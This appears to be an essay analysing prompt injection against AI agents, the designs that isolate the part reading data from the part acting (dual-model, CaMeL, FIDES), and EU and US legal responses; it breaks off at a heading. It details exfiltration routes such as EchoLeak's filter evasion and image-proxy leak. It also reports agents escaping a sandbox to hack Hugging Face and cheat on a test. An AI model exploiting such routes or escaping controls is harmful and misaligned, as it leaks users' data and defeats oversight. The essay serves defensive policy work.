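# Whether law should require architectural isolation for AI agents that handle untrusted data

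## How untrusted data can hijack an agent, and how law can respond

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service, to carry out a task over several steps with little human approval in between. A user might ask one to sort email and draft replies, or to compare prices and place an order. Both tasks require the agent to read untrusted data, meaning content that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouched for. This includes most email and nearly all of the web.

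Text in untrusted data can redirect an AI agent. If a web page contains a sentence that looks like a command, the agent may carry it out as though its user had typed it. This is called prompt injection. Developers have trained models to ignore planted commands and have put filters in front of the models, with partial success. Architectural isolation instead uses ordinary code outside the model to limit what untrusted data can cause the agent to do, on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool the model. The legal question is whether the law should require firms to build agents this way.

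### One stream of text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a tool that screens CVs for recruiters. The developer writes an instruction asking the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the program pastes each candidate's CV underneath. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore the earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the developer's instruction and the candidate's hidden line as a single run of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and only predicts the next token. Nothing in that operation marks the developer's text as a command and the candidate's as material to assess.

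Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such separate channel for data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* quotes a December 2025 statement in which OpenAI called a full solution unlikely. This argument applies to current models, and a future design might keep commands and data apart.

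Training, warning labels around outside text, and filters are model-level defences, which try to make the model ignore or detect planted text. They lower the odds of a successful attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objects that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, a failing score in web security. The remaining 5% matters because an attacker can reword a message any number of times and needs only one version to get through.

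David C advises assuming that an outsider can always confuse the model, and limiting the consequences. The post recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger who emails a company has no right to open its files, so a model reading that email should have none either. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, also gives a test for data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Other harms don't require all three. For example, an agent that can make payments may lose its user's money to a planted instruction without accessing any private documents.

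### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that one email from any outsider could make Copilot leak that material. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim Labs' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain the attack step by step.

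The attack begins with an email to an employee. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch messages that tried to command the assistant, so the email never mentions AI and reads like instructions to the recipient. It is also long, with many sections under headings on everyday office subjects such as onboarding and leave, so Copilot's search is likely to pick up some part of it whatever the employee asks about. The employee does not have to click on anything. When they later ask Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieves part of the email along with internal documents, and the model reads them together.

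The planted text told the model to take the most sensitive information available to it and add it to the end of a web address. Copilot could not send email, so the attack relied on that address to get the information out, past several safeguards. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the common notation for a link, and the researchers used a rarer one. Because a link still needs someone to click it, they had Copilot present the address as that of an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The request therefore went through Teams to the attacker's server, with the secret inside it. The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot's answer did not mention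 it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The safeguards that failed included both a model-level defence and ordinary code, which matters for the argument over isolation. Careful wording got past the classifier, the model-level defence. The link remover and the list of approved sites were ordinary code, which architectural isolation also relies on, and they failed because each had a gap that its designers had overlooked. Code outside the model sets a firm limit only where it covers every route by which data can leave. Copilot also had no barrier between a stranger's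 email and the employer's files once both had reached the model. Reddy and Gujral list such a partition first among their remedies, but their version wraps outside text in tags and instructs the model to disregard any commands there, so it still depends on the model to comply. They write that Microsoft reportedly added an option closer to isolation, which keeps outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts. With that option, Copilot may miss information the employee wanted.

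Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a product in commercial service. That seems too strong, since Willison lists reported leaks going back to April 2023, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Aim makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious material or could extract only very limited data. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, as was ShadowLeak, which worked through a crafted email to users of ChatGPT's Deep Research agent and which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Attacks on the same products have continued. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned a new one that made Copilot reveal a password. There are also signs of real attackers. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web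 Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. This is good evidence that people are attempting such attacks, though weaker evidence of how much anyone has lost.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agent incident that drew the most attention from lawmakers in 2026 had a different cause. That July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and could install software packages only through an internal server. From 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited an unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. By 13 July they had run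 their own code on 41 of its production data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

OpenAI says the agents did this to cheat on the test. No outsider's text prompted them. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package server came from those 198. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in conventional data-processing software, not by hijacking an assistant there. The incident still partly resembles EchoLeak. OpenAI also found that messages from other agents had led some agents away from their assigned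 goal, which comes close to prompt injection, although the senders were OpenAI's own agents working on the same test.

The two events call for different barriers. A sandbox confines an agent that searches for a way out. Copilot only read files it had permission to read and wrote an answer to the employee who had asked. A tighter sandbox around it would not have stopped the leak, because the employee's own browser sent the data out.

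Much of the current US legislation responds to the Hugging Face incident. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes lawmakers' proposals as a response to fears that developers are losing control of their models. One proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would bind only the largest developers. Its triggers include evasion of shutdown, at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A hijacked office assistant that forwards a contract to a competitor would seem to meet none of them. The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses hijacking more directly. According to the summary in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), new federal standards would cover detecting prompt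 injection and controlling what each agent can access. The summary does not mention separating the part of an agent that reads from the part that acts. At least one bill on agents began before the incident. Senator Mark Warner cited the incident when he introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, but he had already released a draft on 29 June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

### Legal routes and the parties they could bind

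The obvious person to pursue is whoever planted the text, but Khanna, a student writing in the *Cornell Policy Review*, doubts that American criminal law reaches that person. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court treated this as a question of whether a gate was up or down. Someone who plants instructions on his own web page passes through no gate, and the agent that follows them has valid permissions. This reading is plausible but unsettled, and Khanna leaves open whether planted text could count as a "command" under another part of the statute. Even a clearer statute would do little about an attacker whom nobody can identify, which is a reason to look to the firms that build and run agents. Law can reach them in three ways.

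The law can set rules that apply before a product is sold, which lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, makes security requirements a condition of selling software and connected devices in the EU. Such a rule may prescribe how the maker builds the product (a design rule) or only the result the product must achieve (a performance rule). An isolation requirement would be a design rule.

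Liability applies after harm has occurred. In negligence, the victim must show that the firm fell below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable firm in the circumstances. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show carelessness. Product liability covers harm from defective products, and how far it depends on fault varies between legal systems. Liability can have an effect even if no statute mentions isolation, because a court could decide that a reasonable firm would have used it. Khanna argues for a negligence duty on those who deploy agents. Bills from October 2026 would go further, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). EchoLeak shows a limit of liability. Because there was no known exploitation of customers, hardly anyone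 had a loss to sue over, however serious the flaw was.

The remaining way is voluntary. Firms make public pledges or follow a technical standard, and the law does not penalise those that decline. Governments can still add pressure as buyers. In *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) writes that the standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

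Under each route, the law must also decide who bears the duty, and EchoLeak involved four candidates. OpenAI was the model developer, because Copilot ran on GPT-4. Microsoft was the agent developer, because it connected the model to mailboxes, files and a chat window. The employer was the deployer, and the employee was the user. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protective software and so has an interest in saying this, but Microsoft's fix supports the claim, since it required no action by customers. OpenAI might have trained a model that was harder to fool, but Microsoft controlled the link remover and the list of approved sites. A duty on deployers alone, which Khanna proposes, would have fallen on an employer whose only real precaution was not to buy Copilot. ShadowLeak also suggests that a duty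 on deployers alone would be misplaced, because the data left from OpenAI's own servers, where an employer's monitoring might never have detected it.

A legal duty may be harder to assign when users assemble agents themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into models, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. One tool might read private files, another browse the web and a third post messages, and the danger may come only from combining them. Willison thinks vendors cannot protect a user who combines tools this way. If so, a duty on agent developers would not protect these users, and placing the duty on users instead would require people with little security knowledge to judge an architecture.

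Agents differ, too, in how much harm a hijack could do. An agent that can only summarise public web pages poses little danger even when planted text fools it, but one that reads strangers' email and can also open company files or move money poses considerable danger. The question therefore has four parts: whether law should require architectural isolation for AI agents that handle untrusted data and, if so, which agents it should cover, who should be responsible (the model developer, the agent developer, the deployer or the user), and which route it should take (rules before sale, liability after harm, or voluntary commitments that the state backs with its purchasing).

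## The designs a legal rule could require

A law that required architectural isolation would have to refer to designs that developers can build. Researchers have proposed several, which differ in what planted text can still change after a model has read it. One task is enough to compare them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Willison (2025) discusses the paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a stranger has edited the notes.

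An undefended agent uses one model for everything. The model reads the request, calls a tool to find the notes, and reads them in the same stream as the request. It makes every later decision after reading the stranger's words. If it follows them, it may fetch the payroll file instead of the document Bob wanted, email it to the stranger, delete the sent message and tell the user that Bob has his document. Through the model, the stranger can use any of the agent's tools on any file the agent can open.

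### Fewer permissions

The mildest remedy is to limit the tools and files an agent can reach. This applies least privilege, a principle much older than language models, which gives each component only the permissions its current task needs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for every agent, whatever its other defenses. An agent should never have wider access than its user, and it should run in a sandbox that contains only the tools and network connections it needs. For example, a common command for finding files can also run programs on them, so the paper suggests replacing it with a tool that only searches. The developer can also have the model choose its tools at the start of a task and use ordinary code to switch off the rest.

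To send Bob his document, the agent has to read the notes, open files and send email. If the developer takes away its power to delete messages, the stranger can no longer hide the theft but can still commit it with the remaining tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox controls whether an agent can open a file, but not where the contents go afterwards.

An agent's permissions are also harder to choose than those of ordinary software. A phone app does the same few things for every user, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent gets its task as a sentence from the user, and the task may change along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which the list was slightly wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it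 ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. `ping` begins by looking up the other computer's address. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the name to be looked up, which would send them to the attacker. As with the Teams service in EchoLeak, the data left by a route that the designers had approved for another purpose.

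### Fixing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the system then allows only those calls. Outside data therefore cannot change which actions the program takes, a property security engineers call control-flow integrity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model plans to read the calendar and then email John Doe. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, because the plan was set before the model read the calendar, but it can still change the body of the email.

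The meeting notes are a harder case because the user has not supplied Bob's address or the document's name. The plan must leave both blank, and the model fills them in after reading the notes. Planted text cannot add a deletion or a second email, but it can cause the agent to send the payroll file to the stranger in the one planned email. How much a fixed plan protects depends on how much the user specified before the agent began to read. It also depends on the tools, because if a plan commits only to finding and moving files, planted text can still cause the agent to move sensitive files to a public network drive.

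Some work does not fit a fixed plan. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent, which has to run code, look at the failure and revise its guess about the cause. If the agent makes a new plan after each failure, any untrusted text the model has already read can shape that plan, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Separating the reader from the actor

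A developer can instead split the agent in two, as operating-system programmers did with other software long before. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they divided OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Previously, the process that read data from the network also held the highest privileges on the machine, so one programming error could give an attacker control of the whole computer. In the new version, a process without those privileges read the network data. It had to send a request for any privileged operation to a second process, the monitor, which checked the request against a short list of permitted ones. It could request a digital signature, for example, but could not obtain the key that produces signatures. Because Provos and colleagues did not expect to remove every error from the code that read network data, they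 designed the split so that an error there would give an attacker very little.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a similar split for language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted data. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them. In OpenSSH, the monitor was conventional code and could safely inspect a request. Here the privileged part is a language model that planted text could also manipulate, so it must never read free text from the quarantined model. It works with references such as $VAR1, which the controller replaces with the real text only when it runs a tool or displays a result.

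With the edited meeting notes, the dual-model design works like this:

1. The privileged model, which has seen only the user's request, tells the controller to fetch the notes. The controller stores them as $VAR1. No model has read the planted text yet, so it has changed nothing.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the document's name and Bob's address in $VAR1. The quarantined model reads the planted text and may obey it. Without tools, the most it can do is return false answers, which the controller stores as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
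3. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the document named in $VAR2 and email it to $VAR3. Planted text cannot persuade it to delete anything or send a second message, because it never sees that text. But the controller uses whatever values the quarantined model returned. If these are the payroll file and the stranger's address, the stranger receives the payroll file.

The DeepMind paper identified this flaw, and Willison wrote that it was new to him. The dual-model design guarantees that planted text cannot choose the agent's actions, but it does not guarantee that the details of those actions are right. In this example, it has the same weakness as a fixed plan. Its advantage over a fixed plan is that the acting model never sees untrusted text, so it can keep choosing tools as the user makes further requests.

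False summaries can also reach the user. If the user asks what the notes say, the quarantined model writes the answer and the controller displays it without the privileged model reading it. Willison imagines planted text that makes the summary include the user's private data in scrambled form, along with an invitation to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture of a monkey. No limit on the agent's tools would prevent this, because the user sends the data. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

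### Letting only narrow values through

A strict split also prevents the privileged model from basing any decision on the content of untrusted data. An agent fixing a bug, for example, cannot read a bug report written by a stranger, so it has to guess what is wrong. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows some information across. The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. These cannot carry an instruction because none of them can hold a sentence. The design also limits how many values can cross at once, to stop an attacker from encoding a message in a long series of them. Willison's original proposal already allowed choices from a fixed list.

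Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median scores, so a single hostile review has little effect. Their calendar agent reduces an email thread to a list of suggested time slots. Their bug-fixing agent passes on the type of bug and the file and line numbers where the fault may lie. A separate model, which is not given the bug report, drafts possible repairs.

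For the meeting notes, a developer could restrict the quarantined model to choosing Bob's address from the user's saved contacts and the document from one project folder. The stranger could still cause the agent to send Bob the wrong file or send the right file to the wrong colleague, but could not introduce a new address, as long as outsiders cannot add contacts.

This design still allows false values, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. They treat this kind of deception as a separate problem from prompt injection, which is a reasonable definition but doesn't help a user whose agent bought the wrong product. The guarantee also depends on the developer classifying the data correctly. Their shopping agent sends reviews to the quarantined model, but the privileged model reads the rest of the product page directly. On a real shopping site, the seller often writes that page and could plant an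 instruction in it. The same technique could cover product descriptions, so this weakness is specific to the demonstration. But a firm could easily make the same mistake and still describe its product as isolated.

Type-directed separation thus relaxes the dual-model design's split to make more tasks possible, so it is not strictly stronger. Hu and colleagues relax the split further in Twin Agent, where the model that reads untrusted data sends short written hints to the model that acts. Ordinary code blocks or shortens any hint above a set length, and a detector screens each hint. They reason that attacks on the newest models need long passages of text to succeed. The design is easier to add to an existing agent, but the short hints are safe only if attacks do need longer text, and a cleverer attacker might find a shorter attack.

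### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, the system in the DeepMind paper, addresses the swapped email address. It keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches tags to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on the system, explains that these tags record where a value came from and who may read it. When the program derives one value from another, the tags carry over. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies. The meeting-notes request now runs as follows:

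1. The privileged model writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it. Planted text cannot add a line, because the privileged model finishes the program before anything opens the notes. The program may contain alternatives, such as sending nothing if the notes show that the meeting never took place. Planted text can affect which alternative runs but cannot create a new one, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*
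2. The quarantined model extracts the name and address. Planted text can falsify both, just as in the dual-model design. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the notes.
3. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email. Suppose that this policy allows only recipients the user already trusts. The stranger's address is not among them, so the interpreter stops and asks the user. Another policy can compare the recipient with the people entitled to read the document, which would keep the payroll file from going to Bob.

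This is an improvement, since the stranger can no longer silently redirect the document. However, the stranger could still change the document's name to that of an old draft that Bob is allowed to read. Every check would pass and Bob would receive the wrong draft, because the policies restrict where data can go but do not test whether the notes are true.

Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so it carries the same tag as a false one. Unless Bob is already a trusted contact, the interpreter has to ask the user for approval even when nobody has tampered with anything. People who see many such requests learn to approve them without reading. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Careful reading may not be enough either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that planted text can make an assistant hide stolen data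 in an email draft in invisible characters, so the user approves a message that looks harmless.

Someone also has to write the policies and update them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy perfectly does not show that it captures what the user wanted. A program cannot reliably enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines what is sensitive, and that changes with the context. Tags also tend to spread. When a model combines several sources, nobody can reliably tell which ones influenced its answer, so the answer has to inherit all their tags. After enough steps, nearly everything may count as both private and untrusted. The developer then has to block useful actions or allow exceptions, each of which needs its own justification.

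### Gaps in the guarantee

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that even the tracking can fail, because a CaMeL program could reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold. If a program emails an outsider only when the balance is high, the interpreter detects that the email depends on secret data and blocks it. But a program can start with a public note that says "rich" and erase it only when the balance is low. When the balance is high, the note is unchanged and keeps its public tag, so a later line can send an email that depends on the note and tells the outsider that the balance is high.

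CaMeL also retries failed runs, using code that sits outside the tracking. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so repeated runs could reveal the secret piece by piece. Both leaks seem less urgent than a swapped address, because they require a program of a particular shape and planted text in the notes does not write the program. But they show that CaMeL's guarantee rests on careful engineering, not a mathematical proof. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that has such a proof, checked by computer. The proof establishes, roughly, that secret data cannot affect what outsiders see, except through whether the program finishes. It also covers what happens to secrets when developers make explicit exceptions that treat chosen untrusted data as trusted.

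The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator followed their original programs, but the coordinator put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that included the extra email.

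No component had malfunctioned, but text that one agent tagged as untrusted had reached the next agent as a command. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's data policies for this test, but a policy that allows only trusted recipients might not have helped, because the outside address now appeared to come from the user. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that only the instructions reach the receiving agent's privileged model. If a law required isolation, checking each agent separately would not establish that a system of several agents complied.

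### From research to products

Developers can already use some of this. Salem, Tople and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft designed FIDES, which labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and uses ordinary code to enforce policies on those labels. Garby and colleagues credit it with a security proof for one fixed pattern of agent, although by design it does not track some indirect leaks of secrets. In May, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for other products, including GitHub's coding assistant. One purpose is to ask users for approval less often, since labels can show that an action is safe.

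Google took a looser approach with the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the agent's output. Google says the dual-model design and CaMeL partly inspired it. The critic may catch many attacks, but the design lacks privilege separation because the main planning model still reads untrusted web pages when it decides what to do next. Google acknowledges that this leaves the planning model vulnerable to prompt injection.

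### General assistants and narrow tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that any design can reliably secure a general-purpose agent, meaning one that takes on arbitrary tasks with powerful tools, while agents and their defences both depend on current language models. They believe developers can secure agents built for one application by making it impossible for untrusted data to trigger a harmful action. Three of the group, Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr, also worked on CaMeL. CaMeL handles a wide range of requests, but only where the privileged model can write the program before any model reads the untrusted data. The privileged model cannot do so when a user tells an assistant to do whatever the next email asks, because the steps depend on what the email says.

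Narrow applications allow simpler designs. A shop's customer-service agent can translate each question into one of a few prepared actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order, and never read the result. Then only the customer's own message could hijack the agent, and it might include text copied from a malicious site. The designs described so far all treat the user's request as trusted, so none of them would stop this attack. The shop can limit the harm by offering only safe actions. If the agent has to write a reply, ordinary code can remove the customer's message from what the model sees before the model writes it.

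When an agent has to sort through many documents, a separate model without tools can read each one. If the agent must send this month's invoices to the accounts department, each model reports only whether its file is an invoice, and a later step sends the matching files. Instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent, but they cannot make the agent send other files or change where the files go.

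The CV-screening tool that David C used to explain prompt injection could work in a similar way. One model per CV fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary code ranks the candidates. A hidden line in one CV cannot damage another candidate's record, but it can still contain an instruction to report twenty years of experience, which may be enough to win the interview. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, since a candidate could also rise in the ranking with an impressive CV. An employer might be less willing to, because the attacker has got what they wanted. An application that leaves the attacker no harmful action to take is secure in their sense, but it can still give a wrong answer that someone relies on.

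Their hardest case is a software engineering agent that reads documentation and code from the internet. In the safest design they consider, a quarantined model converts this material into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The acting model sees only the list, so a planted instruction would have to survive the conversion, which they consider unlikely but do not rule out. However, the acting model also loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. The invoice collector could meet a duty to isolate fairly easily, but a coding agent that met it this way would work without much of what programmers read.

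## The case for requiring isolation by regulation

A firm that sells an invoice collector could isolate it fairly cheaply, but its customers cannot easily find out whether it did. Isolated and undefended agents show the user the same chat window and give much the same answers until someone attacks them. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, even an expert customer cannot examine the code between the model and its tools. Developers also publish little that would help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of 30 agent products, which found that fewer than 20% of developers disclose a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% report an outside safety evaluation.

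A developer that gives up some utility for security may lose sales to a competitor that does not, because customers soon notice when a coding agent can no longer read documentation but never see the attacks that isolation prevented. A rule that applies before sale would bind both developers. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) rests partly on this reasoning, since its recitals give users' lack of information about security as one reason to regulate software.

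Better information for buyers would not solve the whole problem, because some of the people at risk are not customers. A company's mailbox holds messages from job applicants, suppliers and members of the public. An applicant who sends an employer details of an illness has no say in which assistant reads the message, and the employer has little reason to consider the applicant's full loss when it decides what to buy. Governments regulate car brakes partly to protect pedestrians, who likewise have no say in which cars drivers buy.

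Nor does a rule before sale have to wait for someone to suffer a loss, as a lawsuit over EchoLeak would have.

The argument from buyers' ignorance is weaker for large companies, which can demand audits and refuse to buy without them. Microsoft also added FIDES to its toolkit though no law required it to. The argument from harm to third parties holds however well informed the buyer is, and seems stronger.

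### The AI Act's cybersecurity article

The EU may already require some architectural isolation. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). Nannini and colleagues argue that, for an agent, this implies enforcing privileges outside the model.

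They do not count instructions to the model as a security control. A developer may write "do not delete files" in the standing instructions the model receives before every task, but the model may not follow them after a prompt injection. Resilience has to come from a layer that the model cannot override, so the interface to its tools should not offer deletion at all. In their example, an agent that summarises email needs permission to read the inbox, and the developer should connect it only to the reading function, whatever its instructions say. They also call for separate permissions for each type of action, logs that distinguish the user's actions from the agent's, and privileges that shrink when the agent handles less trustworthy input.

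The paper cites Article 15(4) for this duty, but that paragraph concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15(5) covers attackers. The wrong citation does not affect the argument.

Their reasoning is convincing against a developer that relies on instructions alone, but it gives less support for a duty to separate the reader from the actor. The email example illustrates least privilege, which protects well when the task needs few powers. Nannini and colleagues also cite a survey finding that current defences do not stop agents from causing harm with permissions they legitimately hold, and they present enforcement outside the model as the remedy. Granting fewer permissions only partly solves this problem, as the example of the edited meeting notes showed. Their proposal closest to isolation is to reduce privileges when the input is untrusted.

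Article 15(5) also leaves room for defences other than isolation. It requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and it lists measures to detect and respond to attacks alongside measures to prevent them. A developer could argue that a well-trained model, a filter and human approval are appropriate for its product. The article covers inputs designed to make a model err but does not name prompt injection. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified shortcomings in these provisions before the debate turned to agents.

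The larger difficulty is coverage, because the high-risk class depends mainly on the field a system operates in and whose rights it affects. The class includes agents that rank job applicants, but usually not customer-service or coding agents. Article 15 would therefore cover a CV-screening tool, where planted text might win someone an interview, but not an ordinary office assistant that could leak a company's files.

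Even for high-risk systems, the duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed it, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

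### The Cyber Resilience Act, requirement by requirement

The Cyber Resilience Act applies much more widely, to most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Some products with their own EU rules, such as medical devices and motor vehicles, are exempt. The Act's main duties take effect on 11 December 2027. Part I of Annex I lists the security properties a product must have. The manufacturer first writes a risk assessment, which determines how most of the requirements apply to the product.

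An AI office assistant might read strangers' email and be able to open company files and send messages, with only training and a filter to protect it.

The general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks sets the level of security but leaves the means open. An agent that only summarises public web pages could therefore meet it without isolation, but the office assistant probably could not. If the manufacturer accepts in its risk assessment that some outsider's message will eventually fool the model, it will struggle to justify giving that model the company's files and a way to send them out. It could reply that the filter stops most attempts and that the duty does not specifically require isolation.

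**Secure default settings.** The manufacturer would breach this requirement by shipping the assistant with every tool switched on. It could comply without a new architecture by shipping the assistant with sending disabled, or with outside email excluded from its searches, and letting customers change the settings. The Act also lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree on other settings for a tailor-made product.

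**Protection from unauthorised access.** The stranger who plants an instruction never logs in, and the assistant opens only files that its user may open, so every conventional access check passes. Security engineers call the assistant a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own authority. Under a narrow reading of this requirement, the manufacturer complies, for much the same reason that Khanna doubts American computer-crime law covers the attacker. A broader reading seems better in a law about product design, because a company's access controls are not adequate if a stranger can obtain its files by sending it an email.

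Products must protect the integrity of data, commands and programs against manipulation the user has not authorised. This requirement closely fits prompt injection, in which planted text can cause an agent asked for a summary to steal a payroll file. A manufacturer could object that the user's command remained intact and the model simply followed another one as well. No court has had to decide the point.

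One requirement is that a product limit its attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can reach it. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, so the manufacturer cannot close that entry point, but it can reduce the number of tools the model may call after reading a message. An assistant that keeps every tool available throughout probably breaches the requirement, while one with a short list might meet it without separating the component that reads messages from the one that acts.

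**Reduced impact of incidents.** Manufacturers must use mitigation techniques that limit the damage from an incident. This requirement comes closest to the reasoning behind isolation, because it assumes that some attacks succeed. An assistant that relies on training and filters alone would be the clearest breach, because neither limits the damage once planted text has fooled the model. But a sandbox or an approval step would reduce the damage, so the manufacturer could comply without using two models or tracking data as CaMeL does.

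The Act thus gives a regulator good grounds to reject an office assistant that has only model-level defences, but weak grounds to require privilege separation.

### Susceptibility as a "known exploitable vulnerability"

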